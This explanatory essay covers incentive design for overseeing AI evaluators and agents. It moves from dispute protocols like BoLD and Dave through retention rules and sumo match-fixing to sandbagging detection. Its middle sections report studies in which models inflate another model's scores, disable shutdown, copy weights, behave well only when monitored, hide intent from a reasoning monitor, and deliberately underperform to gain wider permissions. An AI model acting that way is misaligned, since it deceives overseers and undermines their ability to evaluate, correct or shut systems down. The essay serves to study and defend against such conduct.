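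In practice, the parties send a hash, a short code calculated from the computer's entire memory, instead of a running total. Finding two different memories with the same hash is practically impossible. For the last step, the referee needs to see only the small part of the memory that the step uses and a proof that this part belongs to the memory both sides agreed on.

One honest party is enough, because the referee checks the disputed step instead of counting votes. That party still needs a reason to check the published result, as the section on audits discusses. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is used commercially to encourage competing parties to be truthful.

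### The defender who wants to lose

Disputes become harder to resolve when an attacker can enter under many names. If the referee eliminates one liar per round, 1,000 false names can take 1,000 rounds. If the honest party fights them all at once, it may run out of money or computing power. A knockout bracket looks like a good solution because it would take only ten rounds and the false claims would eliminate each other.

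But the bracket fails if an attacker volunteers to defend the true result and then loses. Suppose Alice honestly claims that the invoices add up to 40. Mallory enters under two names, claiming 40 under one and 45 under the other, and the bracket matches her against herself. Her answers are as follows:

| Running total after | Mallory defending 40 | Mallory defending 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Two invoices | 10 | 10 |
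| Three invoices | 20 | 15 |
| Four invoices | 25 | 20 |

The referee traces the disagreement to the third invoice, adds 10 and 5, and rules against the defender of 40. If the rules then strike out the total of 40, the false total survives and Alice never gets to defend hers. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) calls this a false flag attack.

Canetti and colleagues avoided the problem by tying each claim to the party that made it, so Mallory's defeat eliminates only Mallory. But then nobody else can represent Alice. The referee also cannot put everyone who claims 40 on one team, because Mallory would join it and give false running totals. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, point out that in the worst case dishonest teammates could force an honest party to justify every step, so the referee might as well do the whole computation.

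Deposits don't fully solve the problem. Under one proposal, the winner of a dispute takes half of the loser's deposit and the system destroys the rest. If deposits are 10, Mallory loses 5 each time she stages a dispute with herself, which is cheap if delaying the result is worth 1,000 to her. A much larger deposit would deter her, but Alice might not be able to afford it.

### Tying the defender to a full record

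Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each party commit at the start to every intermediate result. In the invoice example, Alice commits to the list 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 by publishing one short code that fixes the whole list. Each later answer must come with a proof that it matches the code.

If Mallory commits to the same list, she can no longer say that the total after four invoices is 25, because the referee would reject it. She can refuse to answer, but Alice or anyone else who committed to that list can answer instead. Mallory could also submit a different list that has 25 in fourth place and still ends in 40. The referee treats this as a separate claim, so its defeat doesn't affect Alice's.

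The main drawback is the extra computation needed to produce the record. Nehab and Teixeira tested the method on a program that calculates electricity bills for 100 households in about 10.2 billion steps. To save work, each party first records one state in every 16.8 million and produces a finer record only for the stretch in dispute. Producing the first record increased the running time on a single processor core from 109 to 250 seconds. If members of a team submit different finer records, they split up and compete separately. One honest participant defeated 300 dishonest ones in nine rounds, and the tournament took 128 minutes on one shared machine.

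A dispute on a public network can take much longer because an attacker may be able to block honest messages temporarily. Designers typically assume an attacker can do this for up to a week in total, and they set deadlines accordingly. The 2022 design allows the attacker another week of delay in every round, so nine rounds could take nine weeks, or longer if the dispute has several stages.

Later designs shorten the delay in different ways. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a protocol for Arbitrum, a system that runs computations outside Ethereum, in which the honest side defends its claim against all the false ones at once. In Dave, Nehab and colleagues' protocol, small groups of claims compete in each round, and a claim is eliminated only after it has lost too often for blocked messages to be the reason.

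| Protocol | Matches the honest side fights at once | Delay | Money the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournaments | One | Up to a week or more per round | One cheap deposit per stage |
| BoLD | All | One extra challenge period, about a week | At least 13.4 per cent of what the attacker will spend |
| Dave | Typically one, three or seven | Two to five challenge periods in total | A cheap deposit, with costs refunded later |

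These figures come from Nehab and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that Dave compares well. They estimate that an attacker with about 7.5 times as much money as the honest side could defeat the honest side under BoLD, whereas a rich attacker could only delay the result under Dave. They also calculate that a more detailed record would lower BoLD's requirement from 13.4 to 0.1 per cent, although deposits would stay high and the honest side would need enormous computing power.

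The dispute protocol BoLD has run on Ethereum since February 2025. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, anybody can take part in disputes, whereas the previous protocol admitted only approved participants. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the number of messages an honest party has to send in a dispute at 60 or fewer. In about 1,000 of the blocks that Ethereum adds in a week, an attacker can keep out one of these messages only by filling the block with others that pay a higher fee, which means buying about 60 times as much space as the honest message takes up.

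*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol in which the honest party uses its winnings from one round to fund the deposits for the next, which typically has about twice as many disputes. An honest party that starts with one dispute and doubles the number each round can defeat 1,000 challengers in ten rounds without raising more money for deposits.

### What a review panel can copy

A review panel can adopt the same principle that a claim should not be rejected just because one defender lost. Suppose a critic reports that line 40 of a program exposes customers' passwords, then concedes after a weak reply from the proposer. If the manager closes the matter, the critic has protected the flaw better than by staying silent, because anyone who raises it again will seem to be repeating a refuted complaint. The manager should let any other critic take up the claim, and should close it only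 after checking line 40 herself.

The critic should also have to write out its evidence before the debate begins. The manager and the other critics can then use that evidence even if the critic argues badly or stops answering.

Suppose three critics examine the program, all able to find the flaw, and each has an independent one in five chance of being corrupt. If the manager follows the majority, the flaw passes when at least two are corrupt, which happens 10.4 per cent of the time. If one honest critic can force her to check the line, the flaw passes only when all three are corrupt, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. Neither rule helps if the critics are copies of one AI model and are all corrupt.

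Reopening claims takes time, so a critic could reopen them to obstruct a sound program. The company can require a deposit for each new attempt and refund it if the claim succeeds. As in the computing protocols, a high deposit would also keep out honest critics with little money.

Arguments about software are also harder to match than computations. Honest parties who run the same computation produce identical records, so the referee can tell they are defending the same claim. But two honest critics may describe the same flaw in different words. If the manager treats their reports as separate claims, she may have to hear the same dispute several times. If she combines them, a dishonest critic can join the honest critic's side and misrepresent that side's argument.

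The principle is much less useful when the judge cannot check the final step. The manager can see whether line 40 prints a password, but she may be unable to tell whether an unusual design will cause trouble in five years. Another critic can still take up the claim after the first one concedes, but the manager then has to decide which critic to trust.

Online courts such as Kleros leave such questions to jurors. *Accord* (2026) describes another, for disputes that no machine can settle, such as whether a freelancer has delivered the work a client paid for. Jurors put down deposits and vote, and those who side with the final ruling earn a fee and a share of what the others forfeit. One honest juror is no longer enough, because the service assumes that honest jurors hold most of the deposited money. It is safe only for disputes worth less than

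C* = min(C_stake, C_bribe)

where C_stake is the cost of acquiring a majority of the deposits and C_bribe is the cost of bribing the jurors. The cost of bribery may be close to zero if jurors believe an outsider's promise to compensate them for losing, as the section on peer scoring explained.

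## Rules on who is kept and what they are allowed to do

A juror who hears a single case has little to lose by taking a bribe, while a critic with a steady position risks dismissal by the company. Retention rules rely on this threat, but they also give participants reasons to buy wins, hide their ability and protect one another.

### When a position is worth keeping

Duggan and Levitt, citing Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), write that governments and firms often create incentives for employees to be honest. One is to pay people more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss anyone who cheats.

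Let w be a critic's monthly pay, u what it could earn elsewhere, b its gain from cheating and q the chance that the company finds out. As before, β is today's value of a dollar due next month. The critic stays honest if

q(w − u) · β/(1 − β) ≥ b

The difference w − u is the retention premium. The left side is the chance of dismissal times the value of the future premiums the critic would then lose.

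In the example of repeated encounters, two contractors who kept silent about each other's flaws each gained $5,000 a month. With β at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the premium has to be at least $5,600 a month. The future premiums are then worth $50,000, and a one in ten chance of losing them offsets the $5,000 gain. If the company detects cheating twice as often, half the premium is enough. The condition is the same for a critic that plans to cheat every month until the company catches it.

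Like the shared bonus for debaters, the premium replaces a deposit that the critic may be unable to afford, in this case 50. But the company pays 5.6 every month, whether or not a program has a flaw. The earlier reward for reporting a flaw cost an average of 1.76 per program, so a premium makes most sense for misconduct that no such reward covers.

A critic about to leave has no future premiums to lose. The company can hold back a final bonus until it has audited the critic's last reviews, but with q at 0.1 the bonus has to be 50. If the position pays no premium, long tenure only gives colluders more time to return favours.

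### What an eighth win is worth

A company that can't observe cheating directly may decide whom to keep by counting wins. Suppose it keeps every critic that wins at least eight of fifteen debates, and a place is worth 50. A critic with seven wins and one debate left would pay up to 50 to win it, and an opponent that already has ten wins loses nothing by deliberately losing to it. The premium on being kept, which was supposed to deter bribery, therefore gives the first critic a reason to offer a bribe.

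Professional sumo has a similar cut-off. In each tournament, 66 wrestlers fight fifteen bouts apiece. Those with eight or more wins move up the ranking, and the rest move down. Duggan and Levitt calculate that the eighth win is worth about eleven places, an ordinary win about three, and each place roughly $3,000 a year. If a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day, the first has about $33,000 a year at stake and the second about $9,000. Both can gain if the second loses on purpose and the first compensates him.

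The data cover more than 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers between January 1989 and January 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 per cent of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 per cent with seven and 26 per cent with eight.

On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points one day earlier, 11 points two days earlier and 5 points three days earlier, and it was not significant four days earlier. If these wrestlers had a 50% chance of winning an honest bout and were certain to win a fixed one, an excess of 25 points implies that half of these last-day bouts were fixed.

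When the same two wrestlers met again, the one who had won the bout he needed lost about 10 percentage points more often than in the surrounding bouts between them. Greater effort by wrestlers with more at stake could explain the earlier wins, but not this drop. Results were back to normal one meeting later, and wrestlers who had lost the bout they needed showed no such drop. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers gave back about two-thirds of the extra wins at the next meeting. They consider this too little in return for a thrown bout, so they suspect that wrestlers also compensated each other in some other way, though they have no direct evidence of cash payments.

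Several other findings support match fixing:

- The excess disappeared in three tournaments that took place while the media were covering allegations of fixing.
- It also disappeared when the opponent was still in the running for a prize and so had his own reason to win.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the accused met and one needed the win, he won 26 points more often than usual. Bouts that involved a wrestler on the clean list showed no significant excess.

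Pairs of wrestlers who had met more often in the previous year showed no larger excess, although the theory of repeated encounters predicts that they should find it easier to collude. Deals between stables, the training houses where wrestlers live, may be part of the reason. If wrestlers from two stables did well against each other in other bouts they needed to win, they also did well in the current one. A stable can return a favour through a different wrestler, so the same two men don't have to meet again.

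A designer can remove the gains from this trade by making every win worth the same, as the tournament rule in the previous section does. If a critic's chance of renewal equals its share of debates won, each win is worth one-fifteenth of a place. But a critic with fourteen wins then has a 7 per cent chance of losing its place, and one with five wins has a one-in-three chance of keeping its place. The rule also works only if a place is worth the same to every critic. If it is worth 50 to one critic and 20 to another, the pair still gains 2 from each debate the second throws to the first.

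### Limits on participants who score too well

Other rules restrict participants who do well. A company might move its best critics to harder files without raising their pay, which would give good critics a reason to look average. AI developers do something similar for safety. Bergemann and colleagues quote published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that make deployment depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

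A system can score below its ability but not above it, so one that could score 100 can choose to score 80 if the lower score brings wider permissions. A designer who wants systems to show what they can do must therefore never give a system narrower permissions for a higher score.

Bergemann and colleagues work this out in a model that fits the software example if the AI system repairs programs. A fault has a size θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The designer wants a repair of exactly that size, but the system prefers one that is larger by its bias b. It can't make a repair larger than its ability c, and the designer can forbid repairs above a limit L. The system therefore makes a repair of size

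a = min(θ + b, c, L)

The designer loses (a − θ)², and the system loses (a − θ − b)². If the designer knew the bias b of a fully able system, she would set the limit L at 1 − b. The limit only matters for faults larger than L − b, so the best limit equals the average size of those faults. That average is halfway between L − b and 1, and it equals L only when L is 1 − b. A less able system may be unable to reach this limit, and then its ability sets the limit instead.

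The outcome depends on whether abler systems have more or less bias. The table compares two of the paper's cases.

| Bias | Best limit at ability 0.8 | Best limit at ability 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with ability: b = 0.4c − 0.1 | 0.78 (bias 0.22) | 0.70 (bias 0.30) |
| Falls with ability: b = 0.5 − 0.4c | 0.80 (bias 0.18) | 0.90 (bias 0.10) |

In the first case, the stronger system gains by posing as the weaker one. Its limit rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and its average loss falls from 0.072 to 0.047. The designer can't prevent this as long as she offers the weaker system a looser limit.

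In the second case, the stronger system already has the looser limit, so it has no reason to hide its ability. A system with an ability of 0.9 gets a limit of 0.86 and would prefer 0.90, but it can't pass the test for the higher limit. The designer can therefore give each system its best limit.

If moderately capable systems are the most biased, the best rule sets the same limit for every system in a middle group and allows more to systems that demonstrate greater ability.

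### What a common limit costs

When bias rises with ability, the designer has to set one limit for all systems. If half the systems have an ability of 0.8 and half have an ability of 1.0, with the biases from the first case, the paper's formulas give a best common limit of about 0.74. This is tighter than ideal for the weaker systems and looser than ideal for the stronger ones. The designer's average loss is only about 1 per cent higher than if she could set each limit separately.

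Pooling raises the designer's loss more when the systems differ more. Suppose the weaker systems have no bias and the stronger ones want repairs that are 0.5 too large. With full information, the designer would let the weaker systems do everything they can and limit the stronger ones to 0.5. The best common limit is about 0.65, which makes her loss 25 per cent higher than with full information. A little over half of the increase comes from barring the unbiased systems from making large repairs.

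The model assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with ability, though she can't observe either in a particular system. Real developers don't know this relationship, and it is much of what they want to learn. The designer's only tool in the model is a limit on what the system may do.

A policy that demands stricter safeguards after a high score has the form that causes problems in the model. The safeguards may still be justified, since giving a dangerous system wide permissions could be far worse than a wrong score. But a low score is weak evidence of low ability if the system had something to gain from it. A developer can apply the strict safeguards whenever ability is in doubt, or base them on something the system can't hide, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Tests that reveal hidden ability, covered in the next section, would also help.

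### Dropping the cheats that get caught

A system can end up exploiting the rules without understanding them. If a developer retrains or removes every system it catches misbehaving, undetected misconduct survives. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as evolutionary pressure towards systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

Suppose a pool of a thousand critics contains 100 careless cheats and 100 careful ones. Each round, the company catches and removes half of the remaining careless cheats and 5 per cent of the careful ones. After five rounds, about 3 careless cheats and 77 careful ones remain. The company has removed more than half of the cheats, but 96 per cent of those left are the kind it rarely catches. If it judges the pool by how many cheats it still catches, it will wrongly conclude that few remain.

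Training a system can have a stronger effect than dismissing it, because training changes the system. Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which a model was trained against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent and continued to exploit the task. In another case they cite, training meant to remove a hidden behaviour made the model better at recognising when to conceal it.

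### Evaluators that protect the system they evaluate

A retention rule also affects the person or system that supplies the scores. An evaluator who knows that a low mark will end somebody's career may be reluctant to give one, even without a bribe.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports something similar in AI systems. The researchers placed a model, the critic agent, in a fictional company and asked it either to evaluate another AI model or to manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the critic agent to prevent this. It only learned from files or a memory summary how well the two had worked together.

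*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes the scenarios. In one, the critic agent graded 20 of the other model's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fall below the threshold for keeping that model. In another, it summarised financial results with steady losses that required a C grade, which meant shutdown. In others, the critic had access to a file that could turn off the shutdown, was told whether anyone was monitoring it, or was asked to move or delete files that included the weights.

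All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected another model in some way. Some inflated its scores, and some disabled the shutdown, copied its weights to another server or behaved well only when they thought somebody was watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. These figures measure direct interference, not how often the models gave false scores.

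When Gemini 3 Pro inflated scores, it invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the other model above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less harmful to a company than a false score, because the company knows that it still needs an evaluation.

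The researchers varied the relationship between the two models. The files gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Models protected even uncooperative partners, but they protected cooperative ones more. They also protected themselves more when they knew of a partner. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a partner and 1 per cent of trials without one.

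This behaviour is a kind of collusion without a side contract. The critic agent gets nothing from the model it protects, which may not know it is being protected. In the formula Φ + λΨ given at the start, Ψ would be the protected model's survival. A bounty for informers can't help because there is no deal to report, and peer scoring won't expose the false marks if all the critics share the same reluctance.

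### How far to trust the scenarios

The replication tested five of the original models and confirmed that they protected cooperative partners more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues told the replicators that they had also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged set-up. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore apply to only one version of the model.

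*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports its sample size inconsistently, as 50 trials per condition in one place and 100 in another, and it claims to confirm only the direction of the effect. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the false reports and refusals, and the replicators checked only 50 of its judgements by hand.

Its most informative addition was a human control, which replaced the AI partner with an employee whom the company would fire after a low score and kept the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, misconduct rates did not differ significantly from those with an AI partner. This counts against the idea that AI systems protect each other out of loyalty to their own kind. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, or may have learned from human writing that a good colleague behaves this way, but a company can't rely on the false score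 in either case.

The results also varied with factors that have little to do with loyalty. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did it less. In OLMo, a small model, the combined rate stayed between 15 and 18 per cent through three stages of training. Over those stages, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5 per cent, so a developer who measured only the copying would have concluded that training was working.

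Related experiments on models that resist their own shutdown give a reason for caution about all such scenarios. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance of Gemini 2.5 Pro to unclear instructions. The model was instructed to solve maths problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, but the instructions did not specify which took priority. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that resistance depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared in the prompt. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research in which scheming for self-preservation almost vanished once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal.

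These explanations fit peer-preservation less well. The critic agent's task was to score accurately or to follow rules about files, so protecting the other model went against the task. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved in the replication, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in its written reasoning.

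A more serious doubt is that the scenarios read like stories. A model that sees a file of trust scores, an impending shutdown and a partner's weights within reach may act out the role of a loyal friend. The researchers also ran some scenarios in software that companies use to build AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently, but the shutdown was fictional there too. Song's team says it doesn't know what causes the behaviour and lists role-playing as a possible explanation.

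*Peer preservation in LLMs* also cites a real incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took unauthorised actions to help one another. The incident is evidence that agents can break rules together outside invented scenarios, but not that they inflate scores to save each other from shutdown.

A company can take precautions before it knows the cause. It can avoid telling evaluators what a score will be used for, and keep the cut-off secret so that they don't know how far to inflate scores. Neither precaution is reliable if evaluators can guess the use or the cut-off. A human can also check a sample of the scores, especially those just above the cut-off.

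### Keeping the weights of retired models

Another option is to make a low score less harmful. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave. According to Kahn, it states that the company will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers, and will look for ways to do so even if it ceases to operate.

The effect of such a promise depends on its conditions. Suppose a system has performed badly and can try to inflate its own score, with a 50% chance of success. It values continued use at 10, storage of its weights at 6 and deletion at zero. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether current systems value such things.

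| Policy for retired systems | Value of an honest score | Value of a false score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of them | 0 | 5 |
| Store the weights of all of them | 6 | 8 |
| Store the weights only of those that were honest | 6 | 5 |

The threat of deletion doesn't deter the system from cheating, because an honest score also leads to deletion. Storing the weights of every retired system reduces the gain from cheating from 5 to 2, so a smaller added penalty is enough to cancel that gain. Only the conditional promise makes honesty the better choice without an added penalty. The promise is a form of retention premium, with storage in place of wages.

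In the peer-preservation scenarios, the conditional promise again gives a critic that wants to protect its partner a strong reason to hide cheating, because a report could lead to the partner's deletion. An unconditional promise is therefore better for getting honest reports about others, although a conditional one is better for deterring a system that acts for itself.

Storage may also be worth much less to a system than continued use, because a system that cares about finishing a project gains little from weights that nobody runs. Kahn adds that the promise might lead Claude to think that preventing a model's deletion is an important goal, although the constitution doesn't tell Claude to protect itself or other models.

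### Paying AI systems for disclosure

A designer could instead reward a system for revealing ability it would otherwise hide. In the repair example, the stronger system reduced its loss by 0.025 when it posed as the weaker one. If the designer can offer a reward worth at least that much for proof of full ability, the system does better to reveal its ability and accept the limit of 0.70. Weaker systems can't claim the reward because they can't pass the test. The designer can then set the best limit for each system even though bias rises with ability.

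This kind of payment works well for revealing hidden abilities, because a system can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it. Confessions of bad intentions are harder to reward, because a system without any could invent them to collect the money. Reports about other systems fall in between, and are worth paying for if they lead to evidence the designer can check.

It is also unclear what incentives would work, because the preferences a system has after training may be hard to identify, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. A developer could offer computing time, storage of the system's weights, or money for a cause the system chooses, but each works only if the system wants it. A system that hides its aims is unlikely to report reliably what it wants.

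### Whether a system can believe the promise

Suppose concealment is worth G to a system unless the developer discovers it anyway, which happens with probability q. The developer offers a reward R for disclosure, and the system thinks that it will receive this with probability t. Disclosure is the better choice if

tR ≥ (1 − q)G

With G at 10 and q at 0.1, a reward of 9 is enough if the system assigns payment a probability of 1. The required reward rises to 18 if that probability is 0.5, and to 90 if it is 0.1.

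There are good reasons for t to be low. Once the system has disclosed its secret, the developer can save money by not paying. The system can't sue, and if it is retired, it can't check whether its weights still exist. Developers and researchers also routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, as in the peer-preservation study. A model aware of this practice has reason to treat a generous offer as another test.

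Promises to store weights are easier to believe than promises to pay for disclosure, because storage costs little compared with training and the developer gains little by deleting the weights. But a company that says it will try to preserve weights has only stated an aim, which nobody can enforce as they could a contract.

A developer can make either promise more credible by giving up control of the reward. It could deposit money or a copy of the weights with an outside organisation, under terms that set when to release them. It could also keep a public record of the promises it has made and kept. Later models may learn about this record in training, so breaking one promise would make future ones less effective. Like the contractors who trade favours, the developer then has a reason to keep its word as long as it expects to need cooperation again. To protect its reputation, it would have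 to mark its real offers in a way that experimenters are not allowed to imitate.

Researchers could test whether such promises have any effect by rerunning the peer-preservation scenarios with a credible note that the company will store the other model's weights. If the critic agents acted mainly to prevent deletion, they should stop copying the weights and inflating the scores. If they still inflated the scores, they would be protecting something the promise does not cover.

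## Detecting deliberate underperformance

A developer that can find a hidden ability itself doesn't need to pay the system to disclose it. Similarly, when a critic approves a program with a serious flaw, the company in the software example has to work out whether the critic performed below its ability, whether it did so deliberately, and whether it coordinated with anyone.

Evidence on one of these questions often leaves the others open. A critic that finds the flaw on its second attempt was evidently able to find it, but it may have missed it the first time because it misread its instructions. Two critics that miss the same flaw may have colluded or may share a blind spot.

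### Scoring worse than chance

Neuropsychologists face this problem when someone claiming compensation reports memory loss. They can use a forced-choice test, in which every question has two possible answers and the examinee must guess if necessary. Someone who remembers nothing gets about half the answers right, while someone who avoids the right answers gets far fewer, which reveals that they know them.

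Suppose an examinee gets 30 out of 100 questions right. The probability that a guesser gets k or fewer right out of n is

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. For 30 out of 100, this is about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. The examinee almost certainly wasn't guessing. They must have known many of the answers and picked the wrong ones, so the test shows both hidden ability and avoidance. The main innocent explanation left is that they misunderstood the instructions, for example by marking the answers they wanted to rule out.

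Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who was guessing would get ten in a row wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

Most people who fake impairment are less obvious. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a common memory test in which examinees see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. The test is so easy that a score of 45 or less on a later round raises suspicion, but only a score of 18 or less is significantly below chance at the 5 per cent level. According to *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, the meaning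 of scores below the cut-off but far above chance is unclear, because some neurological conditions may also lower scores.

Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that, in laboratory studies, testing for below-chance scores catches 40 to 60 per cent of fakers and clears about 95 per cent of genuine cases. Nearly half of fakers avoid detection by deliberately mixing right and wrong answers.

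People who pretend to guess can still give themselves away because they imitate chance badly. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 questions, that means about 59 switches where a guesser would average 49.5, a difference of two standard deviations. Over 20 questions, the difference is less than one standard deviation, so a short test will usually miss it.

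Orthey and colleagues tried this on 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and aimed for a random score. Each student was shown a red square and a green square 100 times and had to pick the green one. In the standard version, a randomly chosen faker had a more suspicious number of switches than a randomly chosen simulated guesser about 69 per cent of the time. In another version, some squares were fainter than others. Faintness should make no difference to somebody who sees both colours as the same grey, but accuracy varied significantly with faintness for 28 per cent of the fakers, compared with 5 per cent of simulated guessers.

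### Below-chance tests on language models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models that underperform deliberately score below chance, like the coin-test suspect. Three small models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get about 10 per cent right. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent.

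Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly gave the same answers as before despite the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse by favouring certain letters. It chose E 32 per cent of the time and F 26 per cent, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its score rose by 33 percentage points even though it was supposed to be failing.

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them to pick the option least likely to be correct, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4 and 3 per cent. But they did not interpret "deliberately underperform" as an instruction to avoid right answers.

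The questions always listed their options in the same order, so the wrong answers at E and F might have been unusually tempting. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore rotated the options. When prompted to underperform, Llama still chose E half the time. It scored 72 per cent when the correct answer was at E and 4 per cent when the correct answer was at A. Its overall score without that prompt was 38 per cent.

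This suggests a cheap test that requires only the model's answers. If p_i is the share of answers that go to option i, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 10

The entropy of a model's answers equals 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy was 0.97 when it answered honestly and 0.68 when it underperformed. A fall like this shows that the model has stopped choosing by content, but not why. Only one model produced the pattern, and nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure would also produce it. The main test Cacioli specified in advance was also inconclusive. It required Llama to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, and Llama did so on 37 per cent.

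A more basic problem with using below-chance tests for safety is that they miss a system that scores 80 instead of 100 to avoid restrictions, like the one in the previous section, because its score stays far above chance.

### Adding noise to a model

A developer can also test for sandbagging by damaging the model slightly. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random numbers to a model's weights and gave it the same questions again. This should lower the score of an honest model, but it may raise the score of a sandbagging one by disrupting whatever holds the score down before it destroys the ability.

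They increased the noise in a hundred small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. Because m is the best of hundreds of attempts, φ can be slightly above 1 by luck alone. For models that tried their best, φ was between 1.00 and 1.14. For models that underperformed because of a prompt or special training, it was between 1.18 and 10.3.

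Mistral Large was the most interesting case because nobody had told it to underperform. Its instructions asked for the best possible performance on a maths test, but its files included a developer's note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. It scored lower with this note than with one saying that a model that did poorly would not be deployed, and adding noise raised the lower score by half.

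A high ratio φ suggests that something was suppressing the score, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. Suppose a model deliberately gets 95 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If noise makes it answer at random, its score rises from 5 to 25 per cent and φ is 5, even though the model has recovered no ability. Many of the models in these experiments had instructions to answer incorrectly, which makes them easier to detect than a model that aims for a believable score.

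### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe looks for signs of deception inside the model. While a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from examples. In one common method, researchers collect h while the model plays an honest character and again while it plays a dishonest one, then choose w and b to separate the two. They then average the score over the model's answers on the real test and compare it with the average on ordinary conversations.

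A high score means that the model's internal activity resembles its activity when it was acting dishonestly. This is evidence about intent, but it doesn't show how well the model could have done. The score may also reflect something harmless that the examples had in common. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes behaved differently across models and generalized poorly between kinds of deception.

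### Training the ability out

The most direct way to find out what a model can do is to train it on the task. The tester trains the model on a correct solution to one of the test's tasks and measures how much its score on the whole test rises. One solution teaches little about biology or programming in general, so a large rise suggests that the model already had the ability.

If a model scores higher after seeing a good example, that doesn't show that it was hiding its ability. An honest model may not have understood the required format or thought of working step by step, and one good example can fix either problem. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any method of bringing out a model's full ability. Elicitation is enough if the developer only wants to know what a model can do, but to decide whether to trust the model, the developer also needs to know why it scored low.

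### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared these methods in a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests. Each team had three or four researchers, and a referee enforced the rules.

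The red team made its sandbaggers by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a certain string or format. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, so that the referee could confirm the model still had the ability. Honest models had to stay within five points of their original scores. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

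To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that any honest model was. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

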